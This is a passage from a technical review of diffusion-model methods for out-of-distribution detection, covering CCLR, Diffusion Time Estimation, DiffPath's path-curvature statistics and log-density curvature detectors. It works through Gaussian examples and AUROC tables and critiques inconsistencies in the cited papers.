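In real photographs, unlike in this example, broad shading varies a lot between images and fine detail varies little. Suppose one component of an image has variance $v$ in the ID set and is absent from a smooth OOD image. The expected squared error then falls by $\gamma^2 v/(v+\gamma^2)^2$. This reduction peaks at 0.25 when the noise is about as strong as the component, and drops to 0.01 when the noise is ten times as strong. Missing fine detail therefore lowers the error mainly at low noise, while missing shading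 lowers it at high noise.

However, each missing component lowers the full bound by the same amount, ½, regardless of its size. Most of a photograph's components are fine detail, so most of the reduction for a smooth image would come at low noise, although this assumes that photographs are Gaussian, which they are not.

### Subtracting the low-noise errors

Goodier and Campbell observed a similar pattern in trained diffusion models. They plotted the average error at each noise level for pairs of datasets. When the simpler set was the ID set, the OOD images had higher errors, as hoped. With FashionMNIST's clothing as the ID set and MNIST's digits as OOD inputs, the digits had lower errors than the clothing at low noise and higher errors at high noise. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, SVHN's house numbers had lower errors across the whole range.

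Earlier corrections for complexity relied on something outside the model. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) describes two. One compares the likelihood with the size of the image file after lossless compression, which requires a compression method suited to the type of data. The other compares it with the likelihood under a second, "background" model, which needs suitable training data. Goodier and Campbell use the diffusion model's own low-noise errors in place of the background model.

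For a cut-off $k$ between 0 and the last timestep $T$, they define

$$\mathcal L^{<k} = \frac1k\sum_{t=0}^{k}\Big(0.5+\frac tT\Big)\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\varepsilon\rVert_1, \qquad \mathrm{CCLR} = \mathcal L^{<k}-\mathcal L^{<T}.$$

The Complexity Corrected Likelihood Ratio (CCLR) is meant to be low for OOD images, so its negative serves as the novelty score. For the digits in the clothing example, both parts lower the ratio, because the errors are small at low noise and large at higher noise. For house numbers against CIFAR-10, all the errors are small, so the ratio depends on how the gap between the two sets changes with the noise level.

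The formula departs from the likelihood bound by using the L1 norm, which adds up absolute errors instead of squared ones. Goodier and Campbell also trained their networks with an L1 loss, because earlier work had found that it makes generated images less varied and they wanted a model that stays close to its training data. A network trained this way predicts the median of the possible noise values instead of their mean, so the link to the score and the identity above hold only approximately.

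The other departure is the weight $0.5+t/T$, which reduces the influence of low noise. It averages 1 over the whole range but only 0.55 over the lowest tenth. For an image with the same error $e$ at every level, the ratio with a cut-off at the lowest tenth would be $-0.45e$ instead of zero. The ratio therefore measures both the contrast between noise levels and the overall size of the errors.

To calculate the ratio, they noise each test image to 100 evenly spaced levels and average the weighted errors. Only some of these levels lie below the cut-off, so they repeat the procedure $T/k$ times for the low-noise part. Their published algorithm combines the repeats with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, although their formula uses a simple average. Scoring a test image takes 300 model evaluations at $k=T/2$ and 2,100 at $k=T/20$, compared with ten for MSMA.

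They report these AUROCs:

| ID set against OOD set | All levels | $k=T/2$ | $T/3$ | $T/5$ | $T/10$ | $T/20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.784 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.941 | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.947 |

The ratio separates clothing from digits almost perfectly, and this is the pair on which MSMA did worst. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the reported gain is at most 0.023, and the nearest-neighbour version of MSMA scores higher, at 0.991.

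These results come from random samples of 1,000 test images per set. Sampling alone gives AUROCs near 0.95 a standard error of about 0.005, so most of the differences between cut-offs on CIFAR-10 are too small to be meaningful. Goodier and Campbell also used the OOD results to pick the best cut-off for each pair, though this has little effect here, since even the worst cut-off loses only 0.017. More seriously, they tested the ratio only with the more complex set as the ID set.

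A different correction shows what might happen the other way round. Heng and colleagues, whose own detector DiffPath measures the speed and bending of the path from image to noise, tested a diffusion model's bound with and without a correction based on compressed file size:

| ID set against OOD set | Bound alone | With compression correction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.091 | 0.921 |
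| CelebA against SVHN | 0.105 | 0.972 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.080 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 0.999 | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.519 |

The correction greatly improves detection on the pairs with simple OOD images and greatly worsens it on those with complex ones. Over all twelve pairs that Heng and colleagues tested, it lowers the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.451. They had to take the code for the correction from another project because its inventors had released none, so an implementation error could account for some of the drop. But overcorrection would also produce this pattern. With house numbers as the ID set, complexity is a sign of novelty, and a method that subtracts it removes that evidence. CCLR may well have the same problem, since it counts large low-noise errors as a sign of familiarity. The near-OOD pair, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, suggests a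 further limit, because the two sets are about equally complex and there is little to correct.

A detector can also use a few terms of the bound without subtracting anything. *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation* (Kumar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot hand that turns screwdrivers and valves. A diffusion model proposes several motions from the hand's current position, and the detector averages their KL terms at timesteps 5, 10 and 15. If the likelihood estimate is below a threshold, the robot tries to recover before it continues. Kumar and colleagues took the three timesteps from earlier work and describe the choice as tunable.

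### Two opposite results for the same bound

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the uncorrected bound has an AUROC of 0.941 in Goodier and Campbell's table but 0.091 in Heng and colleagues' table. The 0.941 is also hard to reconcile with Goodier and Campbell's plot, in which CIFAR-10 images have higher errors than SVHN images at every noise level. Neither paper explains the difference, so the following explanations are inferences.

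The two groups may have weighted the noise levels differently. Heng and colleagues calculated the bound with the default code of Improved DDPM, a widely used diffusion model. Goodier and Campbell used their own weight, on a schedule that raises the noise along a cosine curve. With that schedule's usual settings, the true bound weights an error at 1% of the timestep range more than 20 times as heavily as one at the midpoint, while their formula weights it about half as heavily. In the plot, the house numbers have lower average errors at every noise level, so their average total is lower under any positive weights. The change in weights could reverse the ranking if their errors were higher at high noise.

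The L1 loss is another possible explanation. Squaring the errors gives more weight to the few pixels with the largest errors, so squared error and L1 can rank images differently. But Goodier and Campbell say they used L1 throughout, which suggests that the errors in the plot are L1 errors too. If so, the choice of loss could explain a disagreement between the two papers, but not the one within Goodier and Campbell's paper.

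The remaining possible explanation is a reversed AUROC. If an evaluation counts low errors as a sign of novelty, or reports whichever direction gives the better result, an AUROC of 0.059 becomes 0.941. A value of 0.059 would fit the plot, Heng and colleagues' 0.091, and the results of other generative models on this pair, which Bomatter and colleagues call widely replicated. *Resultant* (2024) notes that a diffusion model's likelihood can still fail in this way on hard dataset pairs. A reversed direction is therefore the most likely explanation, though only a rerun of the original code could confirm it.

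How much the correction helps depends on which figure is right. If it is 0.941, the uncorrected errors were already a good novelty score on this pair, and the ratio adds little. If it is 0.059, the correction turns a reversed detector into a good one, a far larger improvement than Goodier and Campbell claimed. Either way, a user can't simply flip the sign of the bound, because Heng and colleagues found that the unflipped bound works almost perfectly when SVHN is the ID set.

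### Guessing how noisy an input looks

Diffusion Time Estimation (DTE) compares noise levels more directly. Some detectors restore an input and compare the result with the original. Livernoche, Jain and colleagues (2023) argue in *On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* that if only the distance between the two matters, a model doesn't need to learn restoration. Their network instead estimates how much noise has been added to an input. The estimate should be low for a familiar input and high for an unfamiliar one, because an unfamiliar input lies far from the data, as a heavily noised one would.

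To see what such a network learns, imagine a training set with a single example, located at the origin. After noising with variance $\sigma^2$, the probability density at a point $x$ is that of a Gaussian. If all variances are equally likely beforehand, the probability of each variance given $x$ is

$$p(\sigma^2\mid x)\;\propto\;\sigma^{-d}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

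This is an inverse-gamma distribution that peaks at $\sigma^2=\lVert x\rVert^2/d$, so the most plausible noise variance is the squared distance from the training example divided by the number of dimensions, $d$. With many training examples, the formula becomes a sum of such terms, one for each example. The closest example dominates the sum when the noise is low, so the estimate is then approximately the squared distance to that example divided by $d$.

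The ideal form of DTE is therefore close to the nearest-neighbour method. Livernoche and colleagues found that averaging the squared distances to several neighbours works better than using only the closest one. They describe the resulting ranking as identical to that of nearest neighbours, but the two differ slightly in their experiments because the standard method uses only the distance to the $k$-th neighbour.

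The trained version avoids storing and searching the examples. Its training procedure takes an ID example, adds noise at one of 300 levels, and asks the network to classify the result into one of seven bins, from almost clean to very noisy. Unlike a diffusion model, the network receives no information about the noise level. At test time it sees the input without added noise and returns a probability $p_b$ for each bin $b$. The novelty score is the average bin number,

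$$\sum_{b=0}^{6} b\,p_b .$$

Livernoche and colleagues use this average because the cleanest bin was usually the most probable, even for anomalies. Anomalies differ from normal inputs in how much probability the network spreads over the other bins. They also trained a version that predicts the inverse-gamma distribution directly. It was accurate at low noise but unreliable at high noise, where an input is about equally far from many training examples.

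They tested DTE on ADBench, a benchmark of 57 anomaly-detection datasets. Most are tables of numbers, and ten are embeddings, which are lists of features that a pretrained network extracted from images or text. When the training data contained only normal examples, DTE had a higher average AUROC than every other method except nearest neighbours. It also beat a diffusion model that restores its inputs, and was orders of magnitude faster because DTE needs only one pass through a small network for each input.

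The comparison slightly favours DTE. Livernoche and colleagues tuned its learning rate and number of bins on all 57 datasets, although with different training runs from those in the final results. For most of the other methods, they used settings from the original papers. DTE still didn't beat nearest neighbours, which fits the theory, because the network learns to approximate that method. DTE's advantage is speed on large datasets, where nearest neighbours is slow because it searches all the stored examples for every new input.

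DTE did much worse on images. In one set of experiments, Livernoche and colleagues treated one category of CIFAR-10 or MNIST as anomalous and the others as normal. They also used VisA, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects, some with flaws. These are the average AUROCs:

| Dataset and detector | Raw pixels | Classifier embeddings | Self-supervised embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DTE network | 0.503 | 0.526 | 0.634 |
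| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours | 0.516 | 0.544 | 0.790 |
| MNIST, DTE network | 0.490 | 0.643 | not tested |
| MNIST, nearest neighbours | 0.841 | 0.769 | not tested |
| VisA, DTE network | 0.645 | 0.811 | 0.819 |
| VisA, nearest neighbours | 0.754 | 0.833 | 0.837 |

Self-supervised embeddings come from a network trained without category labels. For CIFAR-10, that network was trained on CIFAR-10 itself, probably including pictures of the category later treated as anomalous, so these improvements are the least trustworthy.

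On raw pixels, DTE performs at chance on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, apparently for different reasons. On MNIST, nearest neighbours reaches 0.841, so pixel distances contain useful information that the network fails to learn. On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours is itself close to chance, so even a perfect approximation of it would not help.

Distance has the same problem with low-contrast images as the likelihood. In the Gaussian example with 3,072 pixel values, two independent ID images are typically about 78 apart, while a low-contrast image is only about 62 from an ID image. DTE would therefore rate the low-contrast images as more familiar than new ID images.

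## 2024: the speed and bending of the path from image to noise

MSMA and the likelihood bound both examine an image at separate noise levels. DiffPath, which Heng and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024, instead follows the image along its probability-flow path to Gaussian noise and measures how fast the image moves along the path and how much the path bends. It computes these statistics for every ID set with one diffusion model, trained on a broad dataset such as ImageNet, rather than training a network on each ID set.

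### How DiffPath works

DiffPath runs DDIM inversion on an image and keeps the noise predictions $\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1, \dots$ from the successive steps. From them, it computes two numbers:

$$R = \sqrt{\sum_n \lVert\varepsilon_n\rVert^2}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\sum_n \left\lVert\frac{\varepsilon_{n+1}-\varepsilon_n}{\Delta t}\right\rVert^2}.$$

The noise prediction is the velocity of the path, so $R$ measures the rate of change along it. $C$ measures the path's curvature, which is how fast the noise prediction changes from one point to the next. The last step, as usual, is to fit a density on the ID training images. The one-number version, DiffPath-1D, uses only $C$, with a kernel density estimate.

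$R$ is close to what MSMA measures, and Heng and colleagues describe MSMA as a special case of their method. But MSMA keeps its ten norms separate, while $R$ merges them, so two images with very different norms at each noise level can have the same $R$.

Because the network stays the same, an image gets the same statistic whichever set counts as familiar. Swapping the two sets in a pair therefore changes the results little. With 100 steps, DiffPath-1D has an AUROC of 0.999 both for CIFAR-10 against CelebA and for the reverse. MSMA, which needs a new network for each familiar set, has AUROCs of 0.675 and 0.871, respectively.

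On a single A5000 graphics card, each step takes 0.94 seconds for 256 images of 64 × 64 pixels, so 50 steps take about 0.18 seconds per image. Barkley and colleagues point out that the steps must run in sequence because each starts from the result of the last. MSMA's ten evaluations are independent, so they can run at the same time.

### The Taylor-expansion motive

The idea of using the second number comes from research on faster image generation. *GENIE* (2022) starts from the fact that DDIM is Euler's method, the simplest way to follow a differential equation, which moves in a straight line at the current velocity. A Taylor expansion of the path in $\gamma$, the noise relative to the image, shows what Euler's method leaves out:

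$$\bar x(\gamma+h) = \bar x(\gamma) + h\,\varepsilon_\theta + \tfrac12 h^2\,\frac{d\varepsilon_\theta}{d\gamma} + \dots$$

*GENIE* adds the $h^2$ term so that a sampler can take longer steps. Heng and colleagues use the sizes of the $h$ and $h^2$ terms as novelty statistics, reasoning that different datasets need different paths to reach the same Gaussian noise. The expansion shows what the two statistics describe, but it doesn't imply that familiar images will have distinctive values of either.

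The word "curvature" is also used more loosely here than in geometry. A car accelerating along a straight road follows a path with no geometric curvature, but $C$ would be above zero because the car's velocity changes.

Heng and colleagues give another reason why $C$ is an incomplete measure, but it seems to be mistaken. They split $d\varepsilon_\theta/d\gamma$ into a part caused by the movement of the image and a part caused by the change in noise level. They say they compute only the second part, to avoid differentiating through the network, and leave the full derivative to future work. But their formula subtracts the noise predictions at two successive points on the path, between which both the image and the noise level change. *Probability flow solution of the Fokker-Planck equation* (2022) derives the same split for the true score and shows that the derivative along the path is the sum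 of both parts. The difference between successive points approximates this sum. To isolate the second part, DiffPath would have to run the network twice on the same noisy image, with two different values of $t$.

In their conference slides, Heng and colleagues write the quantity as $d\varepsilon/dt$, the correct notation for a derivative along the path. Differentiating with respect to $t$ instead of $\gamma$ only changes how much weight each noise level receives.

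### First results

Heng and colleagues compared the two statistics with the likelihood bound on two pairs of datasets:

| Statistic and base set | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood bound, CIFAR-10 | 0.091 | 0.573 |
| Rate of change $R$, ImageNet | 0.856 | 0.638 |
| Path curvature $C$, ImageNet | 0.965 | 0.998 |

The other rows improve on the first, but they differ from it in both the statistic and the model, because the bound comes from a model of CIFAR-10 and the other statistics from a model of ImageNet. $R$ and $C$ can be compared more directly because they use the same network and the same paths, and $C$ is far better at recognising the faces in CelebA.

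A simple Gaussian model suggests why $C$ might contain different information from $R$. Suppose one component of an image, such as a patch of shading or a fine texture, has standard deviation $s$ in the base set. On the exact path, its share of the noise prediction is proportional to $\gamma/\sqrt{s^2+\gamma^2}$, which rises from zero as the noise level approaches $s$ and then levels off. The component continues to contribute to $R$ at every higher noise level, but contributes to $C$ mainly during the rise. Two datasets with similar $R$ can therefore differ in $C$ if their components have different standard deviations. Resizing also affects fine detail, and Heng and colleagues resized all images to 64 × 64 pixels, so the CelebA result is not yet evidence that $C$ detects faces as new content.

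### A theorem about a different quantity

Heng and colleagues support the use of noise predictions with a theorem about two distributions, $\phi$ and $\psi$, that go through the same noising process:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\phi_0\Vert\psi_0) = \frac12\int_0^T \frac{g(t)^2}{\sigma_t}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\phi_t}\lVert\varepsilon_\phi(x,t)-\varepsilon_\psi(x,t)\rVert^2\,dt + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\phi_T\Vert\psi_T).$$

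The left side is the KL divergence between the clean distributions. The integral adds up the differences between their ideal noise predictions. The last term is zero if both distributions end as the same Gaussian noise.

The weight $g^2/\sigma$ appears to be an error. Heng and colleagues adapted their proof from *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021), which weights the squared difference between the scores by $g^2$. A noise prediction is $-\sigma$ times the score, so the squared difference between scores equals the squared difference between noise predictions divided by $\sigma^2$. The weight should therefore be $g^2/\sigma^2$. The proof omits one factor of $1/\sigma$ when it converts a product of two score differences to noise predictions.

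An example with two Gaussians confirms this. The KL divergence between $N(0,I)$ and $N(a,I)$ is $\lVert a\rVert^2/2$, which is 150 when $\lVert a\rVert^2 = 300$. The corrected formula gives this value, but the printed one gives 100. The error doesn't affect DiffPath's results, because DiffPath uses neither weight, but the corrected weight emphasizes low noise more than the printed one does.

The theorem also assumes the true scores. For a learned network, *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) shows that the KL divergence of the probability-flow model equals the weighted squared error in its scores plus an extra term.

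Even with exact scores, DiffPath would measure the length of only one noise prediction, whereas the theorem concerns the difference between two at the same point. Heng and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that a detector has only the ID score. They answer that a single broad model can approximate the scores of many distributions. As evidence, they show that their ImageNet model maps images from CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA to nearly Gaussian noise.

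But a perfect approximation would make some sets harder to tell apart. Suppose the network used the correct score for every shifted Gaussian. For an image $x_0$ from $N(a,I)$, the noise prediction along the path would then be $\sigma_t(x_0-a)$. Since $x_0-a$ is standard Gaussian noise whatever the shift, $R$ and $C$ would have the same distribution for every shifted set and could not separate them. DiffPath can detect such a shift only because the network applies the base set's score to images from other sets.

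### Shifted Gaussians

To see what DiffPath does detect, take an ideal network for the base set $N(0,I)$ with 3,072 pixel values. On the noise schedule that shrinks the image as it adds noise, the noisy images also follow $N(0,I)$ at every level, so the noise prediction is $\sigma_t x_t$. The exact path is very simple. The drift and the score cancel, $x_t$ stays at $x_0$, and the noise prediction is $\sigma_t x_0$. Hence

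$$R = \lVert x_0\rVert\sqrt{\sum_n\sigma_n^2}, \qquad C = \lVert x_0\rVert\sqrt{\sum_n\left(\frac{\sigma_{n+1}-\sigma_n}{\Delta t}\right)^2}.$$

Each statistic is a constant times the length of the image vector, so $C$ gives no information beyond $R$ here. $C$ is also above zero even though the path has no bend. Using a finite number of DDIM steps changes only the constants.

Now let the ID images also come from $N(0,I)$ and the OOD images from $N(a,I)$, again with $\lVert a\rVert^2=300$. If the shift is uniform, it raises the mean of each pixel by about 0.31. The squared length of an ID image is $3072\pm78$, and that of an OOD image is $3372\pm86$. Ranking the images by length gives an AUROC of 0.995. A density fit gives about 0.990, because it also counts unusually short vectors as likely OOD.

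The result is very different if the ID set is $N(-a,I)$. Its images have exactly the same lengths as those from $N(a,I)$:

| ID set | OOD set | KL divergence | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N(0,I)$ | $N(a,I)$ | 150 | 0.995 |
| $N(-a,I)$ | $N(a,I)$ | 600 | 0.500 |

The sets in the second pair are twice as far apart and have four times the KL divergence, but $R$ and $C$ can't distinguish them. The images themselves are easy to separate, because projecting them onto the direction of $a$ would give two groups whose centres lie about 35 standard deviations apart. In this example, the statistics detect a difference between the ID and OOD sets only if the sets lie at different distances from the centre of the base set.

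### The link to optimal transport

Heng and colleagues use the same family of shifted Gaussians to argue that larger differences should be easier to detect. They draw on optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another while minimising the average squared distance that points move. The optimal map from $N(a,I)$ to $N(0,I)$ subtracts $a$ from every point, and the probability-flow path takes each point to the same place. On the noise schedule in their example, the path's velocity is $-ae^{-t}$, so its first and second derivatives both have length $\lVert a\rVert e^{-t}$.

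They conclude that these lengths should grow as the means of two distributions move apart. But the lengths depend only on each mean's distance from the origin, so $a$ and $-a$ give the same values. The example also uses a different velocity from the one DiffPath records. It uses the velocity of $x_t$, which includes the drift, and computes it with each distribution's own score. In this setting, the noise prediction is $\sigma_t(x_0-a)$, whose length carries no information about $a$.

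The connection to optimal transport is weaker in general than in the Gaussian case. *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022) found experimentally that a diffusion model's map from images to noise was practically indistinguishable from the optimal transport map. However, *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a proof by Lavenant and Santambrogio that the two maps differ in general. Each tiny step along the path is an optimal transport, but the combined steps may not be. The proof uses the fact that the matrix of first derivatives of an optimal map from a Gaussian must be symmetric, while a product of symmetric matrices may not be.

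The dispute over the endpoints matters less for DiffPath than the path between them, because $R$ and $C$ depend on that path and an optimal map determines only where each image ends up. If every image moved to its endpoint in a straight line at constant speed, the second derivative of every path would be zero.

A one-dimensional experiment in *Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) gives better support for path curvature. The ID set consists of three intervals between −1 and 1, separated by gaps. A small network learns the score, and DDIM inversion carries points from the whole range to noise in 100 steps. The curvature summed over the first 20 steps correctly separates the intervals from the gaps. After that, the noisy points fall within regions the network was trained on, and the path becomes steadier.

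In this experiment, the network learned from the ID set itself, so an OOD point lies in a gap in its training data. With a broad base set such as ImageNet, an OOD image may be no further from the training data than an ID image. DiffPath then depends on the ID set having a characteristic range of values within the much wider range of the base set, and only experiments can establish whether it does.

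### Six numbers instead of one

The problem with $a$ and $-a$ also occurs with real images. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, reversing every sign turns a photograph into its negative. Heng and colleagues tested DiffPath-1D on CIFAR-10 against its own negatives and got an AUROC of 0.500. They explain that the two paths are mirror images, so their derivatives have the same lengths.

This explanation requires the network's noise prediction to change sign when the image does, which is exactly true only if photographs and their negatives have equal density in the base set. They don't in ImageNet, where dark skies and pale shadows are rare. The result suggests that the ImageNet model's path curvature hardly reflects this difference, which a person would notice at once.

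DiffPath-6D, the six-number version, keeps some information about signs. For a vector $v$, let $\langle v\rangle_p=\sum_i v_i^p$. DiffPath-6D adds up these sums along the path for $p=1,2,3$, once for the noise predictions and once for their finite differences, and fits a Gaussian mixture to the six totals jointly. The sums for odd $p$ change sign when the vector does. The sum for $p=1$ reflects whether positive or negative entries dominate overall, and the sum for $p=3$ gives more weight to large entries. DiffPath-6D distinguishes CIFAR-10 images from their negatives with an AUROC of 0.994.

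However, the six numbers still don't record where anything is in the image. In the Gaussian example, suppose that the ID images are brighter on the left and the OOD images have the mirror-image pattern. All six numbers then have the same distribution for both sets, and the AUROC is 0.5 again. A network trained on photographs does respond to the arrangement of pixels, but a flipped photograph is usually about as plausible as the original, so DiffPath-6D would probably struggle to distinguish a collection of faces turned to the left from the same faces turned to the right.

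On ordinary dataset pairs, the two versions have different strengths. These AUROCs come from the May 2024 preprint, with the ImageNet model and 50 steps:

| ID set against OOD set | DiffPath-1D | DiffPath-6D |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.965 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 against Textures | 0.966 | 0.997 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.921 |
| CelebA against Textures | 0.827 | 0.935 |
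| Average of all 12 pairs | 0.936 | 0.942 |

DiffPath-6D includes the square of $C$ as one of its six numbers, so it has at least as much information as DiffPath-1D on every pair. Its losses on CIFAR-10 and SVHN must therefore come from the density fit. An OOD image with an unusual $C$ can still look fairly ordinary if its other five numbers are typical. The fit also depends on the choice of mixture. Heng and colleagues used 50 diagonal Gaussians in the preprint, but tried several numbers of clusters and kinds of covariance for the published version. If they chose among these by performance on the OOD test images, the published results for DiffPath-6D are somewhat optimistic.

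*Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) independently tests DiffPath-6D on scientific data. No suitable pretrained diffusion models existed, so the comparison used new ones trained on the ID data. DiffPath-6D had a slightly higher AUROC than the paper's own detector, which works by changing how the generative model learns. This result supports the six statistics but is not evidence for sharing one network between ID sets.

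### Simpler summaries of the path

The later paper *Geometry over Density* uses only two numbers, a "path energy" that adds up the squared lengths of the noise predictions and a "dynamics energy" that measures how much the predictions change along the path. These are closely related to $R$ and $C$. The paper claims that OOD images consistently have higher energy than ID images, whatever the domain.

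That can't be true in general for a method with one fixed network. If SVHN images have higher energy than CIFAR-10 images, then CIFAR-10 images have lower energy when SVHN is the ID set. In the Gaussian example, images with half the usual contrast have a quarter of the usual energy. The detector doesn't depend on the claim, because its published code, *UFCOD*, compares a test image's two energies with those of its nearest neighbours among the ID examples, and so can flag values that are too low as well as too high.

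Reimplementations can also change what DiffPath measures. In their comparison of detectors, Rouzoumka and colleagues start the path from a noised image, so the result depends on a random draw. They also reduce each noise prediction to a single number, such as its mean square, before taking differences between noise levels, whereas DiffPath subtracts the full vectors and then measures the length of the difference. If a noise prediction changes direction but keeps its length, $C$ increases while the difference in mean square is zero. Their results for "DiffPath" therefore can't establish how well the original curvature statistic works.

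### More steps do not improve detection

If $C$ worked because it measured the bending of the exact path, smaller steps should help until the approximation was good enough, and further steps should then make little difference. Heng and colleagues found something else. In the published version of the paper, the average AUROC is 0.931 with 10 steps and 0.910 with 50. The preprint, which reports somewhat different experiments, gives these results for DiffPath-6D:

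| Steps | Average of 12 pairs | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | CelebA against Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.942 | 0.917 | 0.919 | 0.970 |
| 50 | 0.942 | 0.936 | 0.921 | 0.935 |
| 100 | 0.943 | 0.920 | 0.924 | 0.946 |
| 200 | 0.940 | 0.882 | 0.912 | 0.973 |
| 500 | 0.926 | 0.834 | 0.850 | 0.981 |

The average combines opposite trends. Increasing the number of steps from 50 to 500 makes detection much worse on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but better on CelebA against Textures. The number of steps seems to affect which image properties the statistics reflect.

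Heng and colleagues suggest that the decline at high step counts comes from the finite differences, because successive noise predictions become almost identical. Dividing by $\Delta t$ should compensate for this if the network's output is smooth, but it would also magnify any small irregularities. This explanation doesn't fit all the results. DiffPath-1D uses only finite differences, and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN goes from 0.965 to 0.966 between 50 and 100 steps, while that of DiffPath-6D falls from 0.936 to 0.920. This decline, at least, probably comes from the other features in DiffPath-6D or from the mixture fit.

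Coarse steps also distort the path itself, especially for fine detail. Suppose one component of the images has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the base set, and a test image has a typical value of 0.01. The ideal network's noise prediction for this component is $\gamma\bar x/(0.01^2+\gamma^2)$. On the exact path, the component grows with the noise, and the prediction reaches 0.995 at $\gamma=0.1$. If DDIM inversion jumps from the clean image to $\gamma=0.1$ in one step, the component stays at 0.01 because the network predicts no noise at $\gamma=0$. This value is far too small for the new noise level, so the prediction there is only 0.10. Ten equal steps over the same range bring the prediction to 0.66.

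A path with few steps therefore largely suppresses the finest detail, which a path with many steps includes. Whether including this detail helps depends on the dataset pair, which could explain the opposite trends in the table.

Measurements on large text-to-image models also show that computed paths differ from exact ones. An exact path would have the same shape in both directions. *FARI* (2026), a study of hidden watermarks in generated images, found that paths from image to noise (inversion) are consistently less curved than the paths that generated the same images. It attributes part of the difference to traces of the image's broad structure that remain in the final noise. It also warns that a less curved inversion path isn't necessarily more accurate.

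$C$ is therefore best understood as the change in a network's output between chosen noise levels, along a path that depends partly on the step size. A detector that uses $C$ has to process ID and test images with the same noise schedule and number of steps, but it can still work well with very few steps. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses the first three powers of the noise predictions and of their finite differences, as DiffPath-6D does, but takes only five steps from image to noise.

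## 2025: curvature of the log-density and the model's own uncertainty

DiffPath's path curvature measures how the noise prediction changes from one noise level to the next. Log-density curvature measures how the score changes between neighbouring images at a single noise level. It equals minus the trace of the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density, so it is large where the density falls off steeply on all sides. The two quantities can differ completely, as in the Gaussian example with 3,072 pixel values, where the exact path never leaves its starting point but the log-density curvature is 3,072 at every image.

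Two detectors from October 2025 use the curvature of the log-density. SCOPED, by Barkley and colleagues, divides the squared score norm by this curvature. *EigenScore*, by Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, breaks the curvature down by direction to measure how uncertain the model is about the clean image behind a noisy one. A later method, GEPC, compares an image's scores with those of its flipped, rotated or shifted copies.

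### Why the score norm and the curvature balance

Write $s=\nabla \log p$ for the score and $\kappa$ for the log-density curvature. The score equals $\nabla p/p$. Differentiating this quotient and taking the trace gives

$$\kappa(x) = \lVert s(x)\rVert^2 - \frac{\Delta p(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $\Delta p$ is the sum of the second derivatives of the density itself. Now average over inputs drawn from $p$. The average of $\Delta p/p$ is the integral of $\Delta p$, which is zero because the density and its slope vanish far from the data. Hence

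$$\mathbb{E}\lVert s(x)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x).$$

Barkley and colleagues take the ratio of the two, $T(x)=\lVert s(x)\rVert^2/\kappa(x)$, and expect it to be close to 1 for familiar inputs. For a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions, the squared score norm is $\lVert x\rVert^2/\sigma^4$ and the curvature is $d/\sigma^2$, so

$$T(x) = \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{d\,\sigma^2}.$$

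This ratio is the squared distance from the centre divided by its average. With 3,072 pixel values, typical samples have a ratio of 1, give or take 0.03. The all-grey image has a ratio of 0, and an image with half the usual contrast has a ratio of 0.25.

The identity holds on average and doesn't determine the ratio at any single point. In a one-dimensional Gaussian, the ratio is 0 at the centre, 1 at one standard deviation and 4 at two. In the larger example, it is close to 1 only because 3,072 independent values average out. Pixels in a photograph depend on one another, so the ratio for a photograph could vary more.

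Adding Gaussian noise changes a density at a rate proportional to $\Delta p$, so the leftover term $\Delta p/p$ is proportional to the relative rate of change. Where the curvature is positive, a ratio above 1 therefore means that slightly more noise would raise the density at that point, as in a thin region that noise fills in, while a ratio below 1 means that more noise would lower it, as at the top of a peak.

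A Gaussian's log-density has the same curvature everywhere, so the ratio is just the squared score norm rescaled. Curvature adds information when the density has differently shaped regions. Suppose half of the ID images have pixel variance 1 and half have 0.25. Their score norms form two groups, near 55 and 111, but the ratio is close to 1 for both. This helps if both kinds are familiar. If only one kind is familiar, a network that has learned both still gives both a ratio near 1, and the score norm would be the better statistic.

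Dividing can also discard what the curvature has to offer. Take again the two one-dimensional clusters at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose midpoint has a score of zero at every noise level. At $\sigma=1$, the exact values are:

| Point | Squared score norm | Log-density curvature | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster centre, 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| One standard deviation out, 6.41 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
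| Midpoint, 0 | 0 | −5.75 | 0 | 5.75 |

The curvature at the midpoint is unlike that of any familiar point, but the ratio is zero both there and at the cluster centre. Subtracting the curvature from the squared norm would have given the two points different values. Negative curvature may be rare in practice, since Barkley and colleagues report that the curvatures they measured were always large.

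### From the ratio to a detector

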